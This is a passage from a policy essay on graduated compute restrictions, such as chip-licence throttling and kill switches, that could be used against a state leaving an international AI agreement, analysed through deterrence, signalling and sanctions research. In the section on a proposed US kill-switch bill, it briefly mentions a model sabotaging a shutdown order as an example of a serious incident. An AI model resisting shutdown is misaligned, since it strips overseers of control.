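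At first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, so it would be poorly placed to restrict either of them. The notes to the draft mention stronger options for parties worried about withdrawals, including mutual kill-switches and chip licences that several states must approve. Scher and colleagues left these out in favour of what they call minimal deterrence. No provision in the draft would gradually slow a withdrawing state's chips.

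A bill in the US House of Representatives comes closer to throttling, although it deals with companies. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their own models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring graduated controls, from slowing a model's responses or reducing its compute to disabling one capability, suspending the model or shutting it down.

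After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, the department could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would carry out the order itself, since the bill, according to Anadolu Agency, gives officials no direct access to its servers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. The department would have five days to decide, and no answer by then would count as a refusal. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

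The bill is not law, and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its appeal procedure would be the most useful part for an AI agreement to copy. With 90-day licences that expire at an even rate, a state would lose the use of about 6% of its running chips during a five-day review, and the authority could reissue those licences if it lost the appeal. With weekly licences, the state would lose the use of 71%.

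### An agreed consequence or a penalty for leaving

A written schedule of restrictions would considerably improve the remaining parties' legal position. The withdrawing state would have consented to each step, and international law generally lets states agree on special rules that replace the ordinary ones. The remaining parties would not need to prove a breach if the text stated clearly that the restrictions apply after a lawful exit and for how long. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws, suggests that such a clause can last a long time.

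Whether it would look fair is harder to say. A right to leave means little if a country that uses it loses all its AI chips, and a new government may feel little loyalty to a schedule its predecessor signed. One way to judge a schedule is to compare the state's position after leaving with its position had it never joined. Suppose it had 40,000 chips of its own when it signed and bought another 60,000 from members, who sell only to one another. Stopping the 60,000 would take away what it gained by joining, but stopping all 100,000 would leave it worse off than if it had stayed out, which it could reasonably call a punishment. A half-speed cap on every chip would leave it with the equivalent of 50,000, more than it started with.

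The state might reply that without the agreement it would have built more chips itself or bought them elsewhere, and nobody could prove otherwise. The comparison also favours states that make their own chips. A country that had produced all 100,000 chips at home would owe nothing, although its departure might worry the others most. The remaining parties could restrict that country's chips only if it consented to controls in its own products, and it would have little reason to consent unless they accepted the same controls in theirs.

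If the first step follows automatically from the date of exit and is the same for every member, a withdrawing state can see it as a term of the agreement. If the remaining parties vote on each step, the state will suspect that they are punishing it over other disputes, and a large power may expect to escape a step that a small one would face. But an automatic schedule would also restrict a state that left for harmless reasons and still admitted inspectors. Letting the parties vote to waive a step that would otherwise go ahead would allow for such cases and give the state a reason to keep its data centres open to inspection after it left.

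## The argument that partial steps send a controlled signal

Even where the law would let the remaining parties do more, they might prefer a partial restriction because they can use it to send a message. They would show the withdrawing state that they object, how strongly, and what they will do next if it carries on. The argument has five premises:

1. A full shutdown would cost both sides so much that the state would doubt a threat to impose one.
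2. A small step costs the remaining parties so little that the state would expect them to take it.
3. By taking it they show resolve, and the state still has more to lose.
4. They can undo the step, so the state gains by complying.
5. The state understands the step as they meant it.

A small step is believable because the remaining parties give up little by taking it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that they would take a larger one.

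### Why a state might doubt the threat of a full shutdown

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book, Schelling describes a film scene in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where some money is. The captive keeps quiet because both men know he can't reveal anything if he is dead. A threat to switch off every AI chip in a country has a similar weakness. The remaining parties want the state to return to the agreement, or at least to keep its models below the agreed limits, and a shutdown that wrecked its hospitals and banks would give it little reason to do either. The shutdown would also hurt the remaining parties. Their cloud companies would lose customers, and buyers elsewhere would look for chips that no foreign authority can stop. Under a mutual veto, the withdrawing state could also stop signing for their chips.

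Suppose the state expects a full shutdown to do it 100 units of harm and sees a 5% chance that the coalition would impose one. The expected harm is 5. If it expects a half-speed cap to do 15 units of harm and sees an 80% chance of that, the expected harm is 12, so the smaller threat has more influence on its decision. These numbers are invented, and some states would have less reason to doubt the threat of a full shutdown. A state with 2,000 chips and few trading partners would know that the coalition could shut it down with little harm to itself.

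The doubt also depends on what the remaining parties want. Schelling separates deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which makes an opponent act or undo what it has done. A government that deters can make its threat and wait. The threat can be far larger than what it protects, because the government doesn't have to carry it out if it works. A government that compels usually has to start hurting the opponent and continue until it gives way, so it needs a measure it can sustain that long. It also needs a deadline that gives the opponent time to comply but not to delay indefinitely.

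A threat of full shutdown is most useful before any state leaves. Once a state has announced its withdrawal, the threat has failed to deter the announcement, and demanding that the state revoke it is compellence. A throttle suits compellence better because the remaining parties could keep it up for months. They could also make a demand closer to deterrence, such as asking the state not to start a training run above the old limit. The state could comply by doing nothing and never admit that the threat had any effect. Returning to the agreement would be harder because it would be public, and many people would see it as giving in.

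### What a partial step leaves to lose

In his chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling writes that a government can take what it wants by brute force or use coercion to make an opponent prefer to give it up. Coercion works because the opponent expects more harm, so the power to hurt is most useful while a government still holds some of it back. If the remaining parties cap 100,000 chips at half speed, they can still threaten to take away the other half of that compute. After a full shutdown, they can do nothing worse to the chips.

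After a shutdown, the remaining parties would still have some leverage, because the damage grows the longer it lasts and they could offer to end it. But that offer loses value as the withdrawing state finds other ways to run its essential services. The state also stands to lose only the chips that the remaining parties can reach, and it may know better than they do how many there are.

Slow pressure leaves the next decision to the target. Schelling points out that landlords rarely evict tenants by force when they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. He also describes how President Truman stopped supplies to the French army in June 1945 until it left an Italian valley it had occupied. This hurt the French, but it was not quite hostile enough to provoke a military response. Refusing new operating licences would work in much the same way, since it would do little damage at first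 and more only if the state persisted.

The people who feel the pressure may not be the ones who can end it. Schelling notes that the air raids of 1940 terrified Londoners but were a cause of inefficiency for Churchill's government. Throttling compute could similarly hurt the companies that rent out chips and the hospitals that use them, while the ministry behind the withdrawal treated it as a delay. Officials who have staked their careers on leaving the agreement may have nothing to gain by giving in. The pressure would then work only if the people it hurt could influence or replace those officials.

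### What a throttle costs the remaining parties

A coalition that would never go beyond a throttle has an incentive to pretend that it would. A costly signal is a step that shows resolve because a government without resolve would not take it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) analysed two ways to send one. A government sinks costs when it spends money now, for example on mobilising troops, that it can't recover whatever happens. It ties its hands when it makes backing down more damaging to itself, typically by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this also creates a greater risk of war.

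The authority gives up almost nothing by signing a licence for half speed instead of full speed, and a throttle by itself does little to commit the remaining parties to further steps. A public promise to go further would commit them, but they could make that promise without slowing any chips.

Evidence from economic sanctions supports the objection that a signal requiring little sacrifice shows little resolve. Whang and Kim (2015), in *International Signaling and Economic Sanctions*, used a signalling game as a statistical model and found that sanctions fail as costly signals. Sanctions require so little sacrifice that a target cannot tell a resolute sender from a bluffing one. Targets rarely change their view of the sender's resolve after sanctions, and do so much less than after a military challenge. Sanctions usually reduce the sender's own trade, so a compute throttle that required even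 less sacrifice would probably do no better.

The remaining parties could attach costs to a cheap step. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's. Instalment costs are future costs that a sender commits itself to paying whatever the other side does. A throttle lasting months would involve some, such as lost cloud revenue and legal claims from customers. Reducible costs are costs that a sender pays now but can offset if it carries out its threat. The remaining parties would incur them by preparing for a full shutdown, for instance by moving their own companies' work out of data centres in the withdrawing state or by stockpiling minerals they buy from it. They would waste much of that effort if they backed down, but it would make a shutdown cheaper if they went ahead.

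Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each group was told that the threat cost X 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable for every kind of cost. A cost of 2 made it more believable than a threat with no cost only if the cost was reducible. Officials judging a throttle might reason differently from members of the public judging an imaginary war. Still, the result suggests that visible preparations for the next step would add more credibility than modest costs of other kinds.

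Throttling is harder to interpret as a signal because it also weakens the target. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) makes a similar point about mobilising troops, which costs money but also improves a government's chances if war comes. When both effects are modelled together, governments can sometimes bluff. The remaining parties would likewise benefit from a throttle even if they never intended to go further, because it would delay the withdrawing state's next AI model. That state therefore can't infer much from a throttle about what will follow.

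### How much a restriction has to change

A weak signal could be enough for a state that was close to staying. The two-bloc model by Aarne and Petrie gives a way to estimate how close. They call an agreement stable if neither side would gain by defecting first, which requires

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning the AI race, P(doom) is the probability of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, and P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins. As in the earlier calculation, staying in the agreement is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, so the left side is the expected value of defecting.

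With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so the agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below about 74%. With U(W) = 2, the limit drops to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, because a state that valued territory and resources purely by quantity might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would value it at close to 1. They based the 10% for P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

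In this model, a restriction works by lowering P(W|D). The table shows how far that probability would have to fall for a state that starts with an 80% chance of winning.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Staying is better below | Reduction needed from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 10 points |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 6 points |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 24 points |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 5 points |
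| 2.5 | 10% | 44% | 36 points |

A half-speed cap could plausibly lower a state's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, but a 36-point drop would turn a strong favourite into the underdog. Nobody can reliably convert lost compute into a lower chance of winning, and the remaining parties would also have to guess the state's values.

If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, staying in the agreement is better for a state whatever its chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie say this happens when P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). For U(W) = 1.5, the threshold is therefore one third, not two thirds. They also acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.4 instead of 0, the 74% limit falls to about 65%, and a restriction has to reduce the state's chance of winning further.

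Aarne and Petrie modelled a state that cheats in secret, and assumed that the other side abandons the agreement once it finds out. Each side can only cooperate or defect. The model does not cover a state that leaves openly, a group that keeps the agreement going without that state, or a response in steps, so applying it to graduated restrictions means extending it. Aarne and Petrie accept that real conduct varies by degree, from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre, but they doubt that modelling these degrees would overturn their main findings.

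In the model, the first defector's advantage comes largely from the time before discovery, and Aarne and Petrie expect its chance of winning to be near 50% if discovery is quick. A state that announces its departure gives up that head start. With a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, leaving is better than staying only if winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the present balance. A state that leaves openly therefore probably values winning very highly, believes it is already well ahead, or has come to think the agreement is worth less than the 1 assumed in the model. In any of these cases, it would be harder to bring back than a typical member.

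If the agreement has lost value for the state, the remaining parties could offer it concessions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a lagging state could use these to keep a leader in the agreement. Raising the value of cooperation from 1 to 1.1 would move the 74% limit to about 81%. For a state whose chance of winning is just above 81%, that would do as much as a restriction that lowered its chance by seven points.

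The state's decision depends on its own estimate of its chances of winning, which depends on what it expects the remaining parties to do. Suppose it expects a 90% chance of winning if they stop at a half-speed cap and a 50% chance if they go on to a full shutdown. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that they will go on, its overall chance is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, which is above the 74% limit, so it leaves. To change its decision, the cap would have to raise its estimate of the chance of a full shutdown from 30% to about 40%.

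Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability on new evidence, shows when this would happen. If every resolute coalition would impose the cap, the estimated probability that the coalition is resolute reaches 40% only if fewer than about 65% of irresolute coalitions would impose it too. If 90% of them would, the estimate rises only to 32%, and the state still leaves. So the cap is a useful signal only if a fair number of irresolute coalitions would not impose it. The cap could still work without showing any resolve, but only if the lost compute reduced the state's chances enough.

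### Whether relief would follow

The remaining parties can lift a throttle by signing a file, but the withdrawing state has to believe that they will. Schelling argues that any coercive threat needs a matching assurance, because "one more step and I shoot" gives someone a choice only if stopping is safe. The assurance is harder to make convincing when the threat is meant to force an action rather than prevent one. A government that demands a mile of territory has to persuade its opponent that it won't then demand a second, and the aims of coercive campaigns tend to change. If the remaining parties throttled a state's chips until it readmitted inspectors, and the inspectors then found an undeclared data centre, the parties might well demand more before restoring full speed.

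The remaining parties could reduce this doubt by publishing what the withdrawing state must do to end each restriction, and by choosing conditions it can meet before the next step. The state can revoke its notice with one letter, but proving that it has deleted a model might take months. If a harsher step arrived every two weeks, the remaining parties would be punishing the state while it complied.

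A promise not to train large models must be kept indefinitely, so the remaining parties would need some leverage over the state after they lifted the restriction. Operating licences provide it because they have to be renewed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has damaged trust could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections, which would also serve as a pledge.

Pressure can also make complying harder. Schelling recalls that John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State in the 1950s, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island near the Chinese coast, but could not leave it under duress. A government that might quietly have dropped its plans may feel unable to do so once its chips have visibly slowed down. Schelling thinks private or somewhat vague demands are easier to accept because outsiders can't tell exactly when a government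 has met them.

### Whether the state would understand the step

A government that mistakes a throttle for a technical fault receives no signal. A signed notice in each licence would prevent most such mistakes, but some governments might prefer to leave the cause unclear. Schelling imagines a driver who nudges a car that is blocking his way and, if it doesn't move, saves face by blaming a careless chauffeur. A coalition could similarly cut a state's compute by 5% without announcing it, then call it a network problem if the state protested.

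According to *Just Do It* (2024), China typically doesn't acknowledge its economic sanctions as sanctions, so it cannot threaten them in advance and has to send its message by imposing them. The exception is the sanctions it openly announces over American arms sales to Taiwan, which can convey displeasure even if China never carries them out. If the remaining parties to an AI agreement hid a compute restriction, they would likewise be unable to threaten the next one, and that threat is most of the reason for acting in steps. They can announce the restriction in a signed notice in the licence and let diplomats negotiate the terms in private.

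The choice of which chips to restrict can also make the demand clearer. Schelling asks why the Soviet Union, if it wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, would not harass the airline's Pacific routes. One answer is that interference near Berlin makes the demand and its limits obvious, whereas interference over the Pacific leaves the airline wondering what else Moscow wants. Slowing the clusters that train large models likewise points to a demand to limit training. The withdrawing state might see a nationwide throttle as an attempt to hold back its whole economy and doubt that it would end when the training did.

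### Automatic steps and voted steps

The remaining parties could fix the steps in advance or decide on each one when the time came. Suppose five parties remain, and each has an 80% chance of supporting the next step, independently of the others. The chance that the step goes ahead depends heavily on the voting rule:

| Rule | Chance that the step goes ahead |
|---|---|
| All five must vote for it | 33% |
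| Three of the five must vote for it | 94% |
| It happens unless three vote to waive it | 94% |
| It happens unless all five vote to waive it | Over 99.9% |

The governments hold the same opinions in every row. In practice they would influence one another, so the differences would probably be smaller, but a withdrawing state could read the rule in the treaty and judge how likely the step is. A majority vote and a majority waiver are equally likely to produce the step only if every government votes. If several abstain, a voted step fails and an automatic one goes ahead.

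Operating licences suit automatic steps because a chip stops working unless someone renews its licence. Once a state has left and lost its right to renewals, the authority can restrict its chips by doing nothing, whereas officials with a kill-switch have to decide to use it. Schelling's ideal compellent measure does little harm if the opponent complies and great harm if it doesn't, stops automatically on compliance, and can't otherwise be stopped by the government that started it. He found few examples between states. Licences that lapse gradually and resume when inspectors return would come fairly close to this ideal, except that the remaining parties could always agree to renew them early.

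Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to international institutions, which can influence states by creating commitments or by serving as costly signals. A treaty's schedule of steps is mainly a commitment. It could also be a costly signal if it required members to give something up when they joined, for example by fitting the same controls to their own chips.

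Governments may not want to commit themselves so firmly. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states generally avoid tying their hands and keep a way out. Fearon's result suggests they may do so partly because tied hands carry a greater risk of war if the other side doesn't yield. A schedule could also restrict a state's compute in the middle of an epidemic, which is another reason to allow a majority waiver.

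Steps decided by vote are less predictable, especially when the most important government keeps changing course. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial", since President Trump relaxed export controls while Congress pushed to tighten them. A withdrawing state facing voted steps from such a government would have trouble telling a signal from a change of mind. Aarne and Petrie also warn that authorities could abuse discretionary power to restrict particular users' chips.

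Once it has happened, a voted step shows more about resolve than an automatic one. If a half-speed cap takes effect by schedule on the day of exit, the withdrawing state learns only that nobody stopped it, whereas if five governments vote for the cap when they could have done nothing, it learns that all five were willing to act. The remaining parties could combine the two by letting the early steps run automatically and voting publicly on a full shutdown, but the state would then have more reason to doubt that the shutdown would come.

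If all five governments must agree to lift a step, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, a state that does everything they asked has only about a one-in-three chance of getting its compute back. An agreement with automatic restrictions and voted relief would therefore make the threat of restrictions more believable than the promise to lift them. To make both believable, the parties could end a restriction once inspectors confirm compliance, unless a majority votes within a few days to keep it.

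## The argument that partial steps invite retaliation

A withdrawing state may retaliate against a partial restriction even if it fully understands the restriction. It could stop exporting minerals, seize foreign data centres or attack the licensing authority's computers, and the remaining parties would then have to decide whether to respond. The exchange could escalate if either side misjudges what an equal response would be, mistakes a fault for an attack, acts early because it expects worse, or uses the time between steps to protect itself.

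### Misjudging an equal reply

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which six pairs of volunteers took turns pressing on each other's fingers through a small lever, for three seconds at a time. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The experimenters had told both volunteers to press as hard as the other just had, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, and after eight turns it was more than ten times as strong as at the start.

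If governments answered each other with the same bias, a 5% cut in a state's compute would bring a reply worth 6.9%, then one worth 9.5%. After n replies the size would be

5% × 1.38ⁿ

which is 91% at the ninth reply and 125% at the tenth. Nobody can take away more than all of a state's compute, so by then at least one side would be using something else, such as a trade ban or a cyberattack. At one reply a week, this would take ten weeks.

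The cause of the bias makes it doubtful that the 38% applies to governments. The brain predicts and discounts the sensation of its own movements, so people felt their own pressing as about half as strong as an equal outside force. Shergill and colleagues tested this by asking 12 more volunteers to reproduce a force that a motor had applied to their finger. They pressed too hard when they used the other hand directly, but came much closer when they set the motor's force with a joystick. A later paper, *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, describes the same difference between pressing directly and using a joystick or slider. An official who types a 50% speed cap into a licensing system is more like the volunteer with the joystick. Unlike governments, the volunteers also had to reply on every turn, could not talk, and lost nothing by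 pressing harder.

Governments could still misjudge proportion. Krakovsky's *More Tit Than Tat* describes experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which people took turns dividing money. Those who had received what looked like a greedy split were less generous on their own turn, and the splits became more selfish with each change of roles. Money is easy to count, so the bias does not come only from the sense of touch. Keysar concluded that someone who wants to undo a negative act has to give back more than they took.

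A fairly small bias would be enough to cause escalation. If each government counts all the harm it suffers but only 72% of the harm it causes, perhaps because it sees its own measures as forced on it, and retaliates until the two seem equal, each reply will be 1/0.72, or about 1.39, times the last. That matches the finger experiment. If each counts 90% of the harm it causes, replies grow by 11% a turn, and a 5% cut grows to only 14% after ten replies. Both sides would then have months to notice the growth and stop.

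The remaining parties can also avoid matching replies by following a published schedule, which fixes their next step however large the state's retaliation is. If they cap the chips at half speed and the state bans some exports in response, the cap stays at half speed, so the state has no new restriction to retaliate against. This is a strong argument for a schedule over decisions made in anger, but the remaining parties would have to absorb the retaliation, and their voters and companies might not let them.

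Retaliation in another field is harder to measure, since it's unclear how many AI chips a tonne of gallium is worth. World Trade Organization arbitrators can partly solve this problem when a country loses a case and doesn't change its policy, by setting the value of trade that the winner may restrict in return. An AI agreement could appoint arbitrators too, but they would have to put a price on lost computing, and a withdrawing state might ignore their figure.

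### Mistaking a fault for an attack

Tit for tat is a strategy for repeated dealings in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In that game each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. Tit for tat did well because it punished each hostile act once and then forgave it.

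Tit for tat works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose the remaining parties and a state both follow it strictly, and in March a server fault slows the state's chips. The state thinks the slowdown was deliberate and retaliates in April. The remaining parties cooperate in April because they saw the state cooperate in March. In May they retaliate for the state's April move, while the state copies their April cooperation. The two sides then take turns punishing each other indefinitely, although neither meant to start a conflict. The table compares strict tit for tat with two ways of fixing this problem.

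| Month | Both follow strict tit for tat | Remaining parties are contrite | State is generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Chips slow by accident | Chips slow by accident | Chips slow by accident |
| April | State retaliates | State retaliates | State lets it pass |
| May | Remaining parties retaliate | Remaining parties don't answer | Both cooperate |
| June | State retaliates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

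Another mistake can end the alternation by luck, or make things worse by leaving both sides punishing every month. Two strict players who each make the wrong move 1% of the time will, on average, cooperate on only about 75% of moves after 34 rounds. In the long run the figure falls to 50%, and making mistakes rarer only delays the decline.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations of strategies competing over time, and theory to compare ways for tit for tat to recover from mistakes. Generous tit for tat lets some hostile acts go unanswered, and contrite tit for tat does not respond to retaliation that its own mistake provoked. They found the generous version highly effective against players who had not adapted to mistakes. Against players who had, the contrite version was even better at quickly restoring cooperation.

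If both sides ignore one hostile act in ten at random, an accident leads to an average of nine retaliations before one side doesn't respond, compared with two if they ignore one in three. Ignoring more acts ends accidental feuds sooner, but a state that knows a third of its hostile acts will go unanswered may commit some on purpose.

Contrition avoids that problem, but only the side that made the mistake can show it. If the authority's own server failed, it can find the fault in its logs, admit it, restore the lost computing and leave one retaliation unanswered. But if the chips slowed because a data centre overheated, and the state blamed the remaining parties, they would have no mistake to admit and might not know why the state was angry. They would need either generosity or a way to prove that they had done nothing. Attaching a signed notice to every official restriction would provide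 that proof.

This route to retaliation has the most practical remedies. Governments, unlike the programs in the tournament, can also contact each other to explain their actions. The remaining danger is that a state already expecting hostility will not believe the explanation.

### Getting out of mutual punishment

Tit for tat can keep cooperation going but cannot restart it once both sides are punishing, because each waits for the other to stop. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to restart it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). A government announces a small concession, makes it on the stated date whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites the other side to respond with a concession of its choice. The government then makes several more concessions, each verifiable and none large enough to endanger its security. If the opponent takes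 advantage, the government responds to that act and then resumes its concessions.

The remaining parties could use this to reverse a throttle. They might announce that they will raise a state's speed cap from 50% to 60% on 1 March and to 70% on 1 April, and invite it to readmit inspectors to one site or resume a mineral shipment. For a state with 100,000 H100-class chips at typical efficiency, the extra 10 percentage points in March would allow about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the European Union's threshold for a single model. If the state did not reciprocate, the remaining parties could lower the cap again, but they could not undo the computing already done.

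Supporters often cite President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The treaty banning such tests followed in August. But the United States had finished a series of tests the previous autumn, so it gave up little at the time, and the Soviet Union also wanted a treaty. A coalition that gives a rival more compute every month would risk more.

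### Fear of what comes next

A state that signed an AI agreement may doubt that its chips would slow down on command, or that anyone would give the command. The first restriction removes both doubts. That is useful if the state then gives in, but it also gives the state a reason to escape the restrictions.

Suppose a full shutdown would do the state 40 units of harm, and breaking the controls on its chips would cost it 14. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 30%, the expected harm is 12, and breaking the controls isn't worth the money. If a half-speed cap raises its estimate to 40%, the expected harm is 16, and breaking them is worth it. In the two-bloc model, the cap had to produce the same rise, from 30% to 40%, to bring the state back. The more a cap raises the state's estimate, the more reason the state has both to comply and to break the controls, and which effect is stronger depends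 on how costly breaking them is compared with complying. Controls that are hard to break would make partial steps safer as signals.

Besides attacking the controls, the state could put all its chips on its most important model, copy the model to machines that nobody can reach, or retaliate in a field where it is stronger. Studies of violence between individuals conflict on whether aggression deters or provokes. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* suggests that the answer may depend partly on whether people can increase their power to hurt, for instance by fetching a weapon. A state that refines most of the world's gallium could increase its power by withholding exports, but a small state that imports its chips and has few exports that others need may have no similar option.

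Fear of later demands also makes giving in less attractive. Drezner's *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) models senders and targets of economic pressure that both consider expected future conflicts. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he explains that when both expect many conflicts, each fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next one, which can lead to a long deadlock. A published list of harsher steps could make both sides expect many conflicts.

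In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposite ways in which pressure and concessions go wrong. In a spiral, a government punishes an opponent that is mainly afraid, expecting better behaviour, and the frightened opponent becomes more hostile. The government concludes that its punishment was too mild and increases it. In a failure of deterrence, a government makes concessions to an opponent that wants more than it admits. The opponent takes them as weakness, demands more, and doesn't believe the warnings when the government finally decides to resist. Concessions can ease a spiral but worsen a failure of deterrence, while punishment does the reverse.

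MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, course notes on Jervis's chapter, lists conditions that favour firmness or conciliation. Firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such an opponent will take concessions as weakness. Conceding to a demand that both sides consider legitimate is less risky than conceding to one that neither does. Strong states are more likely than weak ones to think their threats produced the concession. Giving away resources that add to the opponent's power is dangerous, since the opponent may then want things it could not previously take.

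These conditions favour different responses to a state that leaves an AI agreement. If it gave proper notice, it is exercising a treaty right and will probably see any restriction as an unprovoked attack, which favours conciliation. But compute adds to its power, because a month of unrestricted training may produce a model that helps it build the next one. That favours firmness, and so does the strength that states most able to leave usually have. The remaining parties could keep the restriction on compute and make concessions whose benefits do not compound in this way. For example, if the state left because it suspected them of cheating, they might let its inspectors into their laboratories.

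Misperception may play little part in the fear. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on spirals reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception and treat separately those that arise from real competition for security. If the remaining parties have published a schedule that ends in a full shutdown, a state that expects one has understood them correctly, and explaining their intentions better would not calm it.

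The remaining members could, however, promise to stop at a half-speed cap unless the state begins a training run above the old limit. A state that left but kept its models small could then predict the worst that would happen to it, and would have less reason to hurry. It should also be less surprised by the members' power to restrict its chips than it would be in an ordinary crisis, since it helped write the treaty and bought the chips knowing they could be restricted. The promise would do little to reassure a state that left in order to train a large model, because that state would still face the harsher steps.

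### Time to adapt

The usual evidence against gradual pressure comes from economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 and judged that sanctions contributed to at least partial success in 34% of them. Under the heading "Slam the Hammer, Don't Turn the Screw", they advise governments to impose sanctions with full force from the start. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 for failed ones. They also cost the target more, at 3.3% of its national income compared with 1.6%, excluding the 1990s sanctions on Iraq as an extreme case. When the governments imposing sanctions wanted a major policy change, the gap was wider, at 5.5% for successes and 0.7% for failures.

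They argue that a target under slow pressure has time to find other suppliers, build alliances and rally its citizens. Meanwhile, firms in the sanctioning countries or their competitors find ways round the measures, and public support for the measures declines. Hufbauer repeats the advice in a later essay, *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, which covers cases up to 2014. He observes that governments have generally ignored it because they preferred to take time to assemble a larger coalition.

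These figures show that short and costly sanctions succeeded more often, but they don't compare gradual sanctions with sudden ones. Neither the averages nor the regression includes a measure of how quickly a sender increased the pressure, and a sender could impose a mild measure all at once or build up to a severe one within a month. A long duration may also be a result of failure rather than its cause, since senders lift sanctions that work and often keep the others for years. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that duration and outcome affect each other. Sanctions against a former ally were short, about four years on average, and often successful. Those in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years, compared with under six where none did.

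The evidence on cost is stronger, though modest. In their main regression, each extra 1% of national income that sanctions cost the target multiplied the odds of success by about 1.2. That would raise a target's chance of giving in from 34% to about 38%. Even severe sanctions can fail. A summary among Tufts University's faculty publications describes two sets of sanctions that did crippling damage without producing any observable concessions, and attributes this partly to unclear and inconsistent demands.

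Many of the easiest cases may also be missing from the data, because a target that would rather give in than suffer sanctions has reason to do so as soon as it believes the threat, before any are imposed. Only five of the 116 cases in an earlier edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' data ended at that stage, according to Drezner's 2003 article. He therefore turned to 195 disputes over trade, labour rights and the environment in which the United States had threatened sanctions through formal procedures that left a record.

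| Subject | Disputes | Success when the threat was enough to end the dispute or Washington dropped it | Success when Washington imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 56% | 33% |
| Labour rights | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environment | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

Washington did not impose sanctions in 69% of the 195 disputes. It won significant concessions in 59% of all the disputes, including those where it only threatened sanctions, but in 42% of those where it imposed them. For trade disputes alone, the gap was not quite statistically significant. All these disputes concerned matters such as tariffs and fishing methods, which are very different from a state's hopes of leading in AI.

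This weakens the case against gradual pressure, because the targets that face long sanctions are mostly those that had already decided not to yield to a threat. Their resistance is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a sudden measure. In many of the environmental disputes, the target changed its policy within days of the first sanctions, once it saw that Washington was not bluffing. A short, mild throttle could have the same effect on a state that had doubted the coalition's resolve.

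Researchers have since built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data to include threats that nobody carried out. These data support part of Drezner's argument. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, report that sanctions often work at the threat stage. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites an analysis of the same data that found threats of severe costs far more effective. This favours announcing a harsh final step, provided the withdrawing state believes the threat.

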